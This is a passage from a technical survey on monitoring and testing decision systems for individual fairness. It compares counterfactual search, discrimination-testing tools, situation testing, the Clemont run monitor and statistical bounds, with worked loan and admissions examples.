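A monitor can also rule out distant counterparts by computing their distance from the original person, without running the system. John's total is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no counterpart's total can differ from his by more than 0.67. The tolerance function permits a gap that large at any distance above 0.335, so the monitor can discard any proposed counterpart farther from John than that.

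### What each monitored decision costs

If the monitor stores the answers it receives, each step needs one new run of the decision system, and the applicant's actual input needs one more. The diesel experiments of Biewer and colleagues give the best guide to how many steps a search needs. They stopped each search after 3,000 steps and write that the technique takes several hundred steps. For a 2020 Audi A6, the search found a driving profile whose predicted emissions broke the limit. For its 2021 successor, 100 searches found nothing close to a violation.

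With 3,000 steps per applicant and one run at a time, Unica's 4,096 applications would take 12.3 million runs:

| Time per run | One applicant | All 4,096 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 3 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 14 days |
| 1 second | 50 minutes | 142 days |

A formula or a small neural network on the university's own computer would fit the first row. A remote service might fit the second or third. If its owner charged one cent per score, monitoring would cost about $30 per applicant. Separate searches for better and worse treatment would double these figures. More computers would let the university process several applicants at once but would not speed up a single search, because each proposal depends on the result of the previous one.

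The algorithm can also take all the applicants at once, comparing every synthetic counterpart with each of the 4,096 actual inputs and keeping the lowest score. Each step still needs only one new run of the system, because the system has already scored the applicants. But the published version returns only the worst comparison in the whole pool, so Unica would learn about only one of her three flagged applicants. A version that kept a separate record for each applicant would fix this, although a counterpart close to one applicant is usually too far from the others to reveal much about them.

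If each run is slow or expensive, the monitor can search on a faster, less expensive imitation of the system. Biewer and colleagues did this with the cars, because driving a real one through hundreds of test cycles is impractical. They built an emissions predictor from records of earlier trips and used it to search for a bad driving profile. They propose then driving that profile with the real car and improving the predictor if it was wrong, but left this last part for future work. In admissions, the monitor could learn an imitation from past scores, search it thousands of times, and run only the worst few counterparts through the real system. A flag would still rest on real outputs, but the monitor would miss any fault that the imitation did not reproduce.

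### Tools that search for discriminatory instances

Software testers have worked on a related problem for much longer. They search for discriminatory instances, which are people whose outcome changes when only a protected attribute changes. Their tools differ in how they choose the next person to test and how much access to the system they need.

Themis, the tool in *Fairness Testing* (2017), draws a random value for every feature and checks whether changing the protected attribute changes the outcome. It only needs to be able to run the system. Its developers tried it on 20 versions of eight financial decision systems, including 12 versions that earlier researchers had built to avoid discrimination. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Themis works more efficiently on systems that discriminate more. This is expected, because random draws rarely hit a rare fault. In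 2026, Akash and colleagues applied Themis to neural networks.

Aequitas added a second phase. According to *Fairway* (2020), the tool first samples at random, then makes small changes to each discriminatory instance it has found to produce more of them. It also needs only the ability to run the system. A tool from IBM researchers, often called SG, tests black boxes differently. It fits a simple imitation of the system around one input, then solves for inputs that would take a different path through the imitation. This is a form of symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns in equations.

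For neural networks, a tester with access to the internals can use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. ADF follows the gradient to people for whom a change in the protected attribute is likely to change the decision. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), ADF took about half as long as Aequitas and a seventh as long as SG to generate 1,000 discriminatory instances. EIDIG speeds up ADF by carrying momentum from one step to the next and recalculating the gradient less often. NeuronFair also uses the activity of individual units inside the network.

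Genetic search needs no such access. It keeps a population of test cases, alters and recombines the most promising ones, and repeats. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) reports that its tool, ExpGA, took less than 0.2 seconds per discriminatory instance and that about 49 per cent of its test cases succeeded, compared with no more than 6 per cent without the genetic step.

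Du and Chen's causal guidance works on top of any of these tools and needs the training data, plus whatever access the underlying tool needs. Du and Chen relax the definition of a discriminatory pair during the search but use the strict definition for the final counts. Before counting, they try to repair each pair that fails the strict definition by finding another record that differs only in the protected attribute, and they discard the pair if no such record exists. In one set of tests on US census records, the guided tools produced an average of 4,314 pairs, of which 649 failed the strict definition and 476 of those could be repaired.

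Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", is the most systematic approach and needs the entire network. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) illustrates it with a tiny network that receives a protected attribute x and another feature y. One unit computes x − y and switches on only if the result is positive. For a person with x = 0 and y = 5, the result is −5 and the unit stays off. The tool, PyCT, records such conditions as it runs the network, reverses one of them, and uses an equation solver to find a value of x that meets the new conditions. The solver returns x = 6, which switches the unit on. The network's output changes from 0 to 1, so the person is a discriminatory instance. If the output had stayed the same, PyCT would have tried another combination of conditions. A second tool by the same researchers,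 PyFair, joins two copies of the network and leaves y unknown as well, so the solver can find both the person and the counterpart.

### Recent comparisons

Du and Chen ran the broadest recent comparison. They tested six tools, with and without causal guidance, on eight datasets and four kinds of model, and let each tool generate 10,000 different test cases. The table gives the number of discriminatory instances, averaged over ten unguided runs on the census records, with sex as the protected attribute.

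| Tool | Access | Neural network (five layers) | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | internals | 3,250 | 1,850 | 1,790 |
| EIDIG | internals | 3,080 | 1,820 | 1,670 |
| ADF | internals | 2,720 | 1,750 | 1,550 |
| ExpGA | outputs only | 2,670 | 1,810 | 1,530 |
| BREAM | outputs only | 2,500 | 1,690 | 1,730 |
| SG | outputs only | 2,260 | 1,500 | 1,390 |

Testers who can see only a model's outputs lose surprisingly little here. The best tool that uses only outputs found 18 per cent fewer instances than NeuronFair on the neural network, and only 3 per cent fewer on the random forest. Du and Chen had to adapt the three tools that use internals to the other two models, because their developers designed them for neural networks. NeuronFair was also the fastest tool on both neural networks they tested, and SG was the slowest. Causal guidance raised NeuronFair's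 count in the first column to 3,610 but lowered ExpGA's to 2,490, and it added at most about 270 seconds to a run.

None of the six tools samples purely at random, so the comparison does not show how much guided search improves on random sampling. A tool's success rate also depends a lot on how it is tested. ExpGA's was 49 per cent in its own evaluation but 22 to 27 per cent in this comparison, depending on whether the protected attribute was race, sex or age.

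Huang and colleagues asked whether a tool can find even one discriminatory instance in a given network. They tested 25 networks from earlier studies and gave PyCT 1,500 people to start from, divided among 30 parallel processes. PyCT found an instance in 23 networks. Fairify, an earlier tool that also uses an equation solver, found one in 19 with a time limit of 30 minutes per network. PyCT succeeded on five networks where Fairify did not, and Fairify succeeded on one where PyCT did not. However, PyCT was allowed to run longer, and it took 40 minutes or more on two of those five networks.

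The time PyCT needed varied widely between networks. In one network it found an instance with the first person it tried, after 80 queries to the solver. In another it needed ten hours and about 147,000 queries. In a third it stopped without finding one after almost 17 hours.

These searches found faults that random sampling had missed. For four of the networks in which PyCT found a discriminatory instance, Huang and colleagues had also drawn 100 random records a hundred times and changed the protected attribute, and the outcome never changed.

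### Why a count of instances can mislead

Most of this research ranks tools by the number of discriminatory instances they find, but one fault can produce thousands of instances. Suppose an employer's system rejects female cleaners and accepts male ones. Its form records 50 regions, 12 months of application and 10 ways of hearing about the job, none of which affects the result. Female cleaners can then appear in 6,000 distinct records, each of which is a discriminatory instance. If the tester counts both people in each pair, as Du and Chen do when they explain the measure, the same fault produces 12,000.

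Now suppose the system has a second fault that affects only five possible records. A tool that reports 6,000 instances of the first fault scores higher than one that reports 500 of the first and one of the second, although only the second tool has found both faults. Many tools favour the first kind of result by design, because their local phase makes small changes to instances they have already found. Requiring all instances to be different, as Du and Chen do, removes identical copies but not near-copies.

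The count also depends on where a search begins. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) gave existing tools better starting points and raised the average number of discriminatory instances they found from 1,803 to 3,038. The systems under test were the same, so the 68 per cent increase does not mean that they were more unfair.

A few researchers have measured how varied the instances are. The ExpGA paper compared 1,000 random instances from each of four tools and found that ExpGA's covered the largest area of the input space. Measuring spread is better than counting instances, but widely spread instances can still come from one fault, as the example of female cleaners in 50 regions shows.

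Saha and colleagues train a decision tree to imitate the system, using the system's own answers, and then spread their test cases evenly over the tree's branches. Each branch covers people for whom the system appears to follow the same rule. Counting the branches that contain discriminatory instances is more useful than counting the instances themselves, because a developer who learns that three branches out of 40 contain them knows roughly where to look. This guidance is only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the system, and a branch that looks harmless may still contain a small fault.

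Large numbers of instances are useful because developers can correct their outcomes and retrain the system on them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, retraining with instances from ADF or EIDIG reduced the share of randomly chosen people whose outcome changed from 9.3 per cent to between 1.0 and 2.6 per cent. PyFair still found a discriminatory instance in every retrained network, although each search took between four and seven hours.

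An examiner who wants to know whether women as a group fare worse needs a different test. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that these tools typically report that discriminatory instances exist, but not whether a difference between groups is statistically significant. A tool that searches for faults produces a deliberately unrepresentative sample, so a success rate of 32 per cent does not mean the system discriminates against 32 per cent of its applicants.

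### From faults in a system to one person's treatment

A high count is even less informative about Rosa, because the tools choose whom to test, and 3,250 discriminatory instances among invented people don't show whether she is treated the same way. Finding out doesn't require a search if only her sex, race and age are changed. Changing her recorded sex takes one extra run, and if the form recorded two sexes, five races and the 74 ages from 17 to 90, trying every other combination would take 739 runs. A search is necessary only when the monitor also changes her other features, such as income and years of work. FairnessMonitor is useful in that case, but a count of discriminatory instances doesn't measure how well it performs there.

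One gradient method does test a single person directly. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They then check whether the changes that would alter this prediction would also alter the decision system's score. If g is the system's gradient at Rosa's description and h is the second model's, the basic test for one protected attribute computes

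(g · h) ÷ (h · h),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results. Suppose the features are the average house price in her postcode and her repayment record. If g = (0.3, 0.4) and h = (0.5, 0), the result is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6, so the system's score depends heavily on a feature that helps to predict the attribute. If g = (0, 0.4), the result is zero, because the system uses only the repayment record.

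The method creates no counterparts, so it avoids implausible ones. But it needs access to the system's gradient, and training the second model requires records that include the protected attribute. Because the method examines only tiny changes, it can miss a cutoff a short distance away. It also reveals little about a decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The basic formula has another weakness. Castiglione and colleagues explain that a point is fair if either gradient is small, yet the first result rises from 0.6 to 6 when h = (0.05, 0). They also offer a version that avoids this problem by scaling both gradients to length 1. However, it treats a system that barely reacts to the postcode the same as one that reacts strongly if the two gradients point the same way.

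Several of the testers' ideas could still speed up a monitor. Genetic search could use F to choose which of Rosa's counterparts to keep, and would need no more access than FairnessMonitor does. If the bank provided gradients, the monitor could follow them towards a lower F. A simpler option builds on the testers' gains from better starting points. Once the monitor has found that moving Alexa's university down by one place raises her score sharply, it could try the same change first for each of the other 4,095 applicants, which would take one run each.

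## Comparing a person with earlier real cases

The searches described so far submit invented people to the decision system. A bank that has already judged thousands of applicants can instead look through its files for people like Rosa and see how they fared. This takes only a record of who applied and what the system decided, with no new runs of the system.

### Situation testing

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned this idea into an algorithm in 2011. They called it situation testing, after a legal method that compares pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute. When a woman complains of sex discrimination, the algorithm finds the k women in the files who are most like her and the k men who are most like her. It then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's:

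Δp = p_women − p_men

Suppose k is 15, and the bank refused 12 of the women most like Rosa and 6 of the men. Then Δp = 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. To judge whether chance could explain such a gap, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, compute a lower bound:

Δp − 1.645 × √((p_women(1 − p_women) + p_men(1 − p_men)) ÷ k)

The bound here is above zero, at 0.13, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the bank had refused nine of the men, Δp would be 0.20 and the bound would be −0.07, so Rosa's complaint would have little support.

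This formula is too lenient for small groups. If the bank refused three of the 15 women and none of the men, the bound would be 0.03, which counts as significant. But if the bank refused three of the 30 people at random, all three would be women 11 per cent of the time.

Larger groups give more reliable statistics but include people less like Rosa. If k is large enough for the groups to contain every woman and every man in the files, Δp is the difference between the two sexes' overall refusal rates, and the test is no longer about her in particular. The result also depends on the distance measure used to find the neighbours. The original algorithm averages the differences across all features. According to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024), Lenders and Calders later developed a way to learn the features' weights from data.

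### Looking for men like her counterpart

Situation testing compares Rosa with men who have her income and work history. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that if being a woman has held back her income and work history, these men are not her equals, because they reached the same position with less effort. Their version, counterfactual situation testing, still uses the women nearest to Rosa but chooses the men nearest to her causal counterpart. In the causal model used earlier, this counterpart has eight years of work and earns $43,000, so the algorithm would look for real men like him. Zhang, Wu and Wu had already applied causal inference to the problem in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, but they looked for similar people in both groups.

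Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both versions on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. They generated the data from equations that lowered women's salaries and bank balances. The simulated bank ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. With k at 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women, and the counterfactual version flagged the same 55 and another 233. The table shows the result of applying the bank's formula to the average salary and balance of each group of neighbours.

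| | Nearest women | Nearest men | Men nearest to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 women flagged by both: bank's measure | $224,800 | $227,900 | $257,300 |
| Share refused | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| 233 women flagged only by the new version: bank's measure | $210,000 | $209,900 | $240,300 |
| Share refused | 92% | 99% | 5% |

In this example, a man and a woman with identical finances always get the same decision. Ordinary situation testing still flagged 55 women because their matches were imperfect. These women were close to the cutoff, and the nearest men were slightly better off, which put most of those men on the other side. For the other 233 women, men with similar finances fared no better, and the whole gap comes from the income and savings that the causal model adds to each counterpart.

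The model was correct here because Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the data from it. With real applicants, nobody can check the model so directly, and Alvarez and Ruggieri treat it as a view that the people involved have agreed on. They concede that testing for this kind of discrimination in data already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. A flag is only initial evidence of discrimination, and the bank may still be able to justify using income.

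The method does not flag every disadvantaged woman, though. In the introductory example, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance under $8,000, while her male counterpart has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. He reaches only about $120,000 on the bank's measure, so the bank would refuse men like him too.

They also used records of 21,790 American law school applicants, with an admission rule they devised. For race, the counterfactual version flagged 256 non-white applicants and the ordinary version flagged 33. For sex, the numbers were 78 and 77, which suggests that sex made little difference to grades and test scores in the causal model.

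Alvarez and Ruggieri found only eight non-white women who had a gap both when compared by race and when compared by sex, but 130 who had one when non-white women were treated as a single group. They take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise discrimination against such combined groups. However, among the women flagged only as members of the combined group, the comparison by race showed average refusal rates of 93 per cent for non-white people and 23 per cent for white people, while the comparison by sex showed 96 per cent for women and 94 per cent for men. Many of these women would have had a strong complaint about race alone, but the first count excluded them because it also required a gap by sex.

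The neighbours can also be used to check a single causal counterpart. In the loan data, 376 women were refused while their counterparts would have been approved, but only 241 of these cases also showed a significant gap between the two sets of neighbours. In one of the remaining cases, the bank's rule approved the counterpart but refused all 15 of the real men nearest to him. The rule involves no chance, so it would always approve this counterpart. But the finding is fragile, because a small error in the causal model could have produced a counterpart whom the rule would refuse, as it did the men near him.

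### Checking each new decision against the files

Situation testing needs a protected attribute and a set of past decisions to analyse. Clemont, the tool presented in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, works without protected groups and checks each decision as the system makes it. The examiner chooses a distance ε (epsilon) within which two people count as similar, and a largest acceptable outcome distance δ (delta). Clemont stores every decision. When the system gives a new person x the outcome z, Clemont returns every stored person x′ with outcome z′ for whom

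d_In(x, x′) ≤ ε and d_Out(z, z′) > δ.

This is the threshold form of the tolerance function, applied only to real people. Anyone Clemont returns is a witness, meaning a case that shows a violation. Suppose the bank approved Lena, who has seven years of work and earns $38,000, and now refuses Rosa, who has six years and earns $36,000. If income is divided by $100,000 and years of work by 40, they differ by 0.02 in income and 0.025 in work. Their L∞ distance is the larger difference, 0.025. This is below an ε of 0.05, so Clemont returns Lena's case.

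Clemont combines the two conditions into one distance between decisions so that it can find witnesses quickly. This distance equals the input distance if the outcomes differ by more than δ, and infinity otherwise. A witness is then any stored decision within ε of the new one. Finding all such decisions is a standard computer science problem called fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search.

The simplest method is to compare each new case with every stored one. For Unica's 4,096 applicants, this would take about 8.4 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. With millions of stored cases it becomes slow, and an index helps. A k-d tree, for example, repeatedly splits the cases in half so that a search can skip regions that are too far away. But most indexes are designed for a fixed collection, and rebuilding one after every decision would take more time than it saves.

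Clemont therefore rebuilds its index only periodically. It adds new cases to a short list and checks them one by one, while using the index to search older cases. When the list reaches a chosen length τ (tau), Clemont moves its contents into the index and starts a new list. Suppose rebuilding takes 200 milliseconds and checking one listed case takes 0.0001 milliseconds. The average extra time per decision is then about 200/τ + 0.00005τ milliseconds, which is lowest when τ is 2,000. At that length, rebuilding the index and searching the list each add 0.1 milliseconds per decision.

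Clemont also offers an index based on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing yes-or-no facts. The index divides each numerical feature into intervals of width ε, which places each person in a box, and records which boxes are occupied. If a new person's box and all the adjacent ones are empty, nobody similar has applied. If an adjacent box is occupied, the tool compares the cases in the nearby boxes directly, because people in adjacent boxes can be more than ε apart. This index works only with the L∞ distance.

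### How often it finds violations

Clemont's developers tested it on three standard datasets, using the L∞ distance with ε set to 0.16. They took both ordinary neural networks and networks trained to be individually fair from each of two earlier projects, one by Ruoss and others and one by Khedr and Shoukry. The table gives the percentage of decisions for which Clemont found at least one witness.

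| Records | People | Ruoss, ordinary | Ruoss, fairness-trained | Khedr, ordinary | Khedr, fairness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Adult (US census) | 48,800 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | 6,200 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 40.6 |

Fairness training reduced the rate wherever it was above zero, but one fairness-trained network still had a rate of 40.6 per cent on COMPAS. The two projects' networks differ more from each other than the ordinary networks do from the fairness-trained ones. The rates alone can't show which network is better, because a network that gave everybody the same answer would have a rate of zero.

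The rates also depend on ε and on how many people are compared. On the scales used for Rosa and Lena, two people would count as similar at an ε of 0.16 even if their incomes differed by $16,000 and their work histories by six years. Any sensible cutoff would put the two people in many such pairs on opposite sides. The zeros for German Credit may be partly due to a shortage of close neighbours, since the dataset has only 1,000 people, described by 31 features.

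One unusual case can also raise the rate sharply. If the bank approves one applicant and then refuses 99 others who are almost identical, Clemont reports 99 violations. Clemont returns all the witnesses for each decision, so an overseer can see that the same approval triggered all 99 reports.

The checks are fast. The developers ran them on ordinary laptops, with these average times per decision in milliseconds:

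| Records | Comparing with every case | k-d tree | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Adult | 0.69 | 1.21 | 5.38 |
| COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.50 |

At this size, the indexes barely help. On a physics dataset of 10.5 million entries, the decision diagram was fastest when there were few features and ε was large, but in tests on images it became the slowest as the number of features grew. Even the slowest time in the table is far below the three seconds that a search for synthetic counterparts would need to run a fast decision system 3,000 times.

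### The need for a suitable neighbour

Real cases also avoid the problem of implausible counterparts. Because Lena is a real applicant, the bank cannot dismiss her as an impossible combination of features. But this comparison can reveal a violation only if someone like Lena happened to apply.

Often no earlier case is similar enough to compare. Suppose an employer gives each applicant five marks between 0 and 1, and the marks are spread evenly and independently. For an applicant near the middle on every mark, the chance that another applicant is within 0.05 on all five is one in 100,000. The chance of finding at least one such neighbour among 4,095 others is about 4 per cent. Widening the permitted difference, ε, to 0.16 would give about 14 neighbours, but they would be much less alike. Real applicants cluster more than this, so people with common backgrounds have more neighbours. People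 with unusual careers have the fewest and so get the least protection, although a decision system may well be most erratic with them.

The order of applications matters too. If Rosa applies before Lena, Clemont raises no alarm when the bank refuses Rosa. It raises one when the bank approves Lena, and by then Rosa may have gone elsewhere. The overseer has to realise that the person who needs help may be the witness rather than the applicant whose decision set off the alarm.

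Clemont must also keep everyone's data, whereas a group-fairness monitor like the one in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) can work from running totals. Showing Lena's file to Rosa as evidence could violate Lena's privacy; using an invented counterpart avoids this problem. If the bank replaces its decision system between the two applications, Clemont may also report a violation that neither version would have committed alone.

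These limits reflect a difference between the fairness of a system and the fairness of a run, which is the sequence of decisions that the system has actually made. A run is fair if no two similar people in it received dissimilar outcomes. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* proves two facts about the relation between them:

- Every run of a fair system is fair, because a rule that holds for all possible pairs also holds for the pairs that occurred.
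- A fair run can come from an unfair system. To see why, take any fair run and change the system's outcomes for two similar people who never applied. The run stays exactly the same, but the system is now unfair.

One violation in a run therefore proves that the system breaks the rule, but a run without violations doesn't show how the system would treat people who have not applied. Clemont's developers regard the narrower requirement as an advantage, because a cutoff does no practical harm if nobody is near it. That is reasonable for judging a system's record but less so for judging how it treated one person. If two universities use the same system and both reject Alexa, one may have a similar applicant on file who was admitted, and the other may not. Clemont would then flag her rejection only at the first university, although the system treated her identically at both.

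### Using real and synthetic cases together

Counterfactual situation testing already combines the two approaches by using an invented person to decide which real people to look for. A monitor could combine them in other ways.

A monitor can use a real witness to choose which synthetic cases to test. Lena's case shows that the bank treated two similar women differently, but not whether income or work history made the difference. The monitor can find out with two extra runs. Rosa scores 44 with Lena's income and her own six years of work, and the bank still refuses her. With her own income and Lena's seven years, she scores 53 and gets the loan, so the extra year made the difference. If two people differ in ten features, there are 1,022 ways to mix their features, so the monitor would have to change the features one at a time or search among the mixtures.

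A synthetic test can also guide a search of the files. The bank can add a year to the work history of every refused applicant who has six years, and count the real people whom the cutoff affected, just as the monitor could reuse the change to Alexa's university. If the monitor finds several counterparts for the same person, it can show the overseer the one closest to a real applicant first and keep the rest.

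The university can also use the files to decide which applicants to prioritise when the number of runs is limited. Suppose it can run a full synthetic search for only 500 of its 4,096 applicants. It can first check every applicant against the stored cases, which takes almost no computation. Applicants with a witness already have evidence for Unica to examine, and those with many similar neighbours who received similar scores have at least some reassurance. The check provides no information about applicants without close neighbours, so the university should search for their counterparts first.

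## What a search that finds nothing does and does not show

In Unica's story, the monitor flags three of the 4,096 applicants and finds nothing wrong for the other 4,093. A clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag. Its strength depends on the size and shape of the faults the system might have, and on how the monitor searched for them.

### Proof of unfairness but not of fairness

Biewer and colleagues prove that if their monitor returns a negative fairness score, the decision system has broken the chosen rule. The proof is short because the score comes from two real outputs of the system. If the system is deterministic, Unica can confirm a flag by running it again on Alexa's description and her counterpart's. The proof covers only the rule, so a violation is not necessarily an injustice if the distance or tolerance function is badly chosen.

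A positive score does not guarantee that every counterpart satisfies the rule, since the monitor may have run out of time before reaching one that breaks it. Computer scientists call such a method sound but not complete, meaning that every violation it reports is real but it may miss some. If the lowest score it found is 0.2, the true lowest score is 0.2 or less, and could be far below zero. Biewer and colleagues therefore describe the lowest score found in their diesel experiments as an upper bound.

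Alexa's description has only three numbers, so an examiner can test every counterpart close to her in 4,851 runs. If none reveals unfair treatment, that proves the system treats her fairly within that neighbourhood. With longer descriptions, the examiner can only give a probability.

### What random samples can rule out

Suppose a share p of the counterparts in an applicant's neighbourhood break the rule, and the monitor draws counterparts from that neighbourhood at random. Each draw misses the rule-breaking counterparts with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

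| Share that breaks the rule | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The last column is roughly 3 ÷ p. After 3,000 clean samples, an examiner can therefore be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than a thousandth of the neighbourhood. Many applicants could still have violations that the search misses. If 100 applicants each had violations in one ten-thousandth of their neighbourhoods, a monitor that drew 3,000 samples for each would flag only about 26 of them.

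When applicants are described by many features, a faulty region often fills only a small share of the neighbourhood. A region half as wide as the neighbourhood in each of 20 features holds only 0.5²⁰ of the volume, or about one millionth. Finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about 3.1 million samples. At a millisecond per run, that is 52 minutes for one applicant and 149 days for all 4,096. If the fault depends on only three of the 20 features, the region holds an eighth of the volume and 23 samples are enough. The difficulty therefore depends on how many features the fault involves, which the examiner doesn't know in advance.

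The share also depends on how the monitor draws its samples. Real applicants cluster, so a region that fills a millionth of the input space can contain many of them. A monitor that draws counterparts from a generator trained on past applicants would find such a region sooner, but would take longer to find faults that affect people with unusual backgrounds.

### Slopes and isolated jumps

A guided search can do far better than these figures if the system's scores change gradually. In the altered hiring system, John's score fell steadily as his skill mark fell, so the monitor could use the result of each run to help choose what to try next.

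An isolated jump gives no such hints. Suppose everyone near John gets the same score as he does, except people whose five marks are all between 0.04 and 0.06 higher than his, who get 0.30 less. The tolerance function allows them a gap of at most 0.241, so the system breaks the rule. But outside this small box the observed gap is zero, so F equals the permitted gap, which grows with distance. The search therefore keeps moving back towards John's own description. If the monitor searches for the lowest normalised score instead, every counterpart outside the box scores 1 and the search moves at random.

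If the monitor considers everyone within 0.1 of John on each mark, the box takes up one hundred-thousandth of that volume, and random sampling would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. No method that uses only outputs can reliably do better when the box could be anywhere. Until the monitor runs a counterpart inside the box, it gets the same answers a fair system would give.

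*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* reports on one network where only 0.4 per cent of the inputs that the search tried were discriminatory. A random walk took 820 seconds on average to find the first discriminatory input, and simulated annealing took 1,602. The times varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance, but they show no benefit from guiding the search. Across all the networks searched, however, annealing was the fastest of three methods to find a discriminatory input in 72 per cent of cases.

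Systems made of hand-written rules or decision trees have many flat regions and sudden steps, so a monitor that tests one should spend part of its budget on random samples.

### Why scores from different searches are not comparable

The lowest score found can fall but never rise as a search continues. Suppose the normalised scores of an applicant's counterparts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lowest score among 100 randomly chosen counterparts will be about 0.01 on average, and the lowest among 1,000 will be about 0.001. The second score looks ten times closer to a violation, even though the applicant and the system are the same.

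A monitor with a time limit would give better scores to applicants it checks when the server is busy, because it completes fewer runs and so has fewer chances to find unfair treatment. Biewer and colleagues want overseers to be able to compare scores between people. That requires, at a minimum, the same number of runs and the same search settings for everyone. Printing the number of runs next to the score would also help.

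*Statistical inference for individual fairness* tests four classifiers on real data by searching for altered records on which each performs badly. The fairest classifier passed however long the search ran, but the test rejected the unfair ones only after enough search steps. The paper recommends searching for as long as the budget allows.

An examiner can also measure how good a search is by planting faults. A small program placed between the monitor and the system could lower the score in a randomly chosen box near each of 100 test applicants. If the search finds 80 of the boxes, it has about an 80 per cent chance of finding a fault of that size and shape. Real faults may have other shapes, but a search that finds only five of the boxes gives little reassurance.

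### A statistical test of the average

The test in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* checks whether a classifier performs much worse on people similar to those in a sample than on the sample itself. It requires the correct outcome for each person in the sample, a measure of distance between people, and access to the classifier's gradients.

1. For each person in the sample, follow the gradient towards a similar person on whom the classifier does worse.
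2. Divide the loss for the altered person by the loss for the original. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, so a ratio near 1 means that the change made little difference.
3. Compute the average ratio S and the standard deviation V over all n people.
4. Reject the classifier as unfair if S − 1.645 × V ÷ √n is above 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 is adapted from an American employment guideline that every group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If S is 1.40 and V is 1.2, the test rejects the classifier with a sample of 400 people, which gives 1.30, but not with a sample of 100, which gives 1.20.

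In ten repetitions on the US census records, the statistic averaged 3.68 for an ordinary neural network, and the test rejected the network every time. The statistic averaged 1.02 for a network trained with the method of Yurochkin and colleagues, and the test never rejected that network. The second network's balanced accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the ordinary one.

With a large enough sample, a classifier that meets the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being rejected, however short the search. The chance that an unfair classifier passes has no such bound, because a poor search makes every ratio look acceptable. A low false alarm rate therefore makes only the rejections credible, although the paper suggests that passing such a test certifies fair behaviour.

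The guarantee also assumes that the distance is correct. In a simulation, the correct distance ignored one direction. When the researchers tilted that direction by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject some classifiers that were fair by the correct distance.

For an individual applicant, the larger problem is that the test measures an average. If the ratio is 1 for 99 per cent of people and 20 for the remaining 1 per cent, the average is 1.19. The classifier meets the limit, but an applicant in that 1 per cent would learn nothing from the result.

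### Estimating the worst case from the largest gaps

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that deals directly with extreme cases, such as the hottest day of a summer. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the change in a person's score when only a protected attribute changes. The method fits a curve to the 50 largest changes in a group, and the curve's shape parameter indicates how likely even larger changes are. If the parameter is negative, the changes have a finite maximum. If it is near zero, larger changes become rapidly less likely. If it is clearly positive, very large changes remain plausible and the method gives no guarantee.

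Before fitting the curve, the method checks that the largest values vary as the theory requires. If a group has too few suitable values, a generator adds realistic invented people until the values pass the check or 20 minutes have gone by.

Their main example is a neural network that predicts high incomes from the US census records. Changing the recorded race lowered the scores of white people by 0.04 on average and raised those of Black people by 0.03. The worst cases were much larger:

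| People assessed | Expected largest rise, white people | Expected largest rise, Black people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Among the next 1,000 Black people, then, the person the network disadvantages most would be expected to score 0.42 higher if recorded as white. The researchers then retrained the network with a standard method for reducing group differences. A measure of the average difference in error rates fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have approved the change. But the expected largest rise in score per 1,000 people increased to 0.93 for white people and 0.80 for Black people.

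Monjezi and colleagues obtained a usable curve in 76 of 80 cases, covering nine datasets and four kinds of model. Some of these fits look doubtful. The shape parameter was −0.08 for both groups in the census example, but −141 and −347 in two of the other cases. Such large negative values suggest that the largest observations were nearly identical rather than that they followed the expected curve.

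The theory also requires independent samples from an unchanging population. The census figures are fairly reliable because the sample contained 25,658 white and 3,076 Black people, more than the numbers in the table. Predictions for much longer periods assume that the pattern continues beyond the data, and they would not reflect an isolated jump that affected nobody in the sample. To use the method for one applicant, a monitor would have to draw that applicant's counterparts at random, because each proposal in a guided search depends on the one before.

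### How many queries any tester needs

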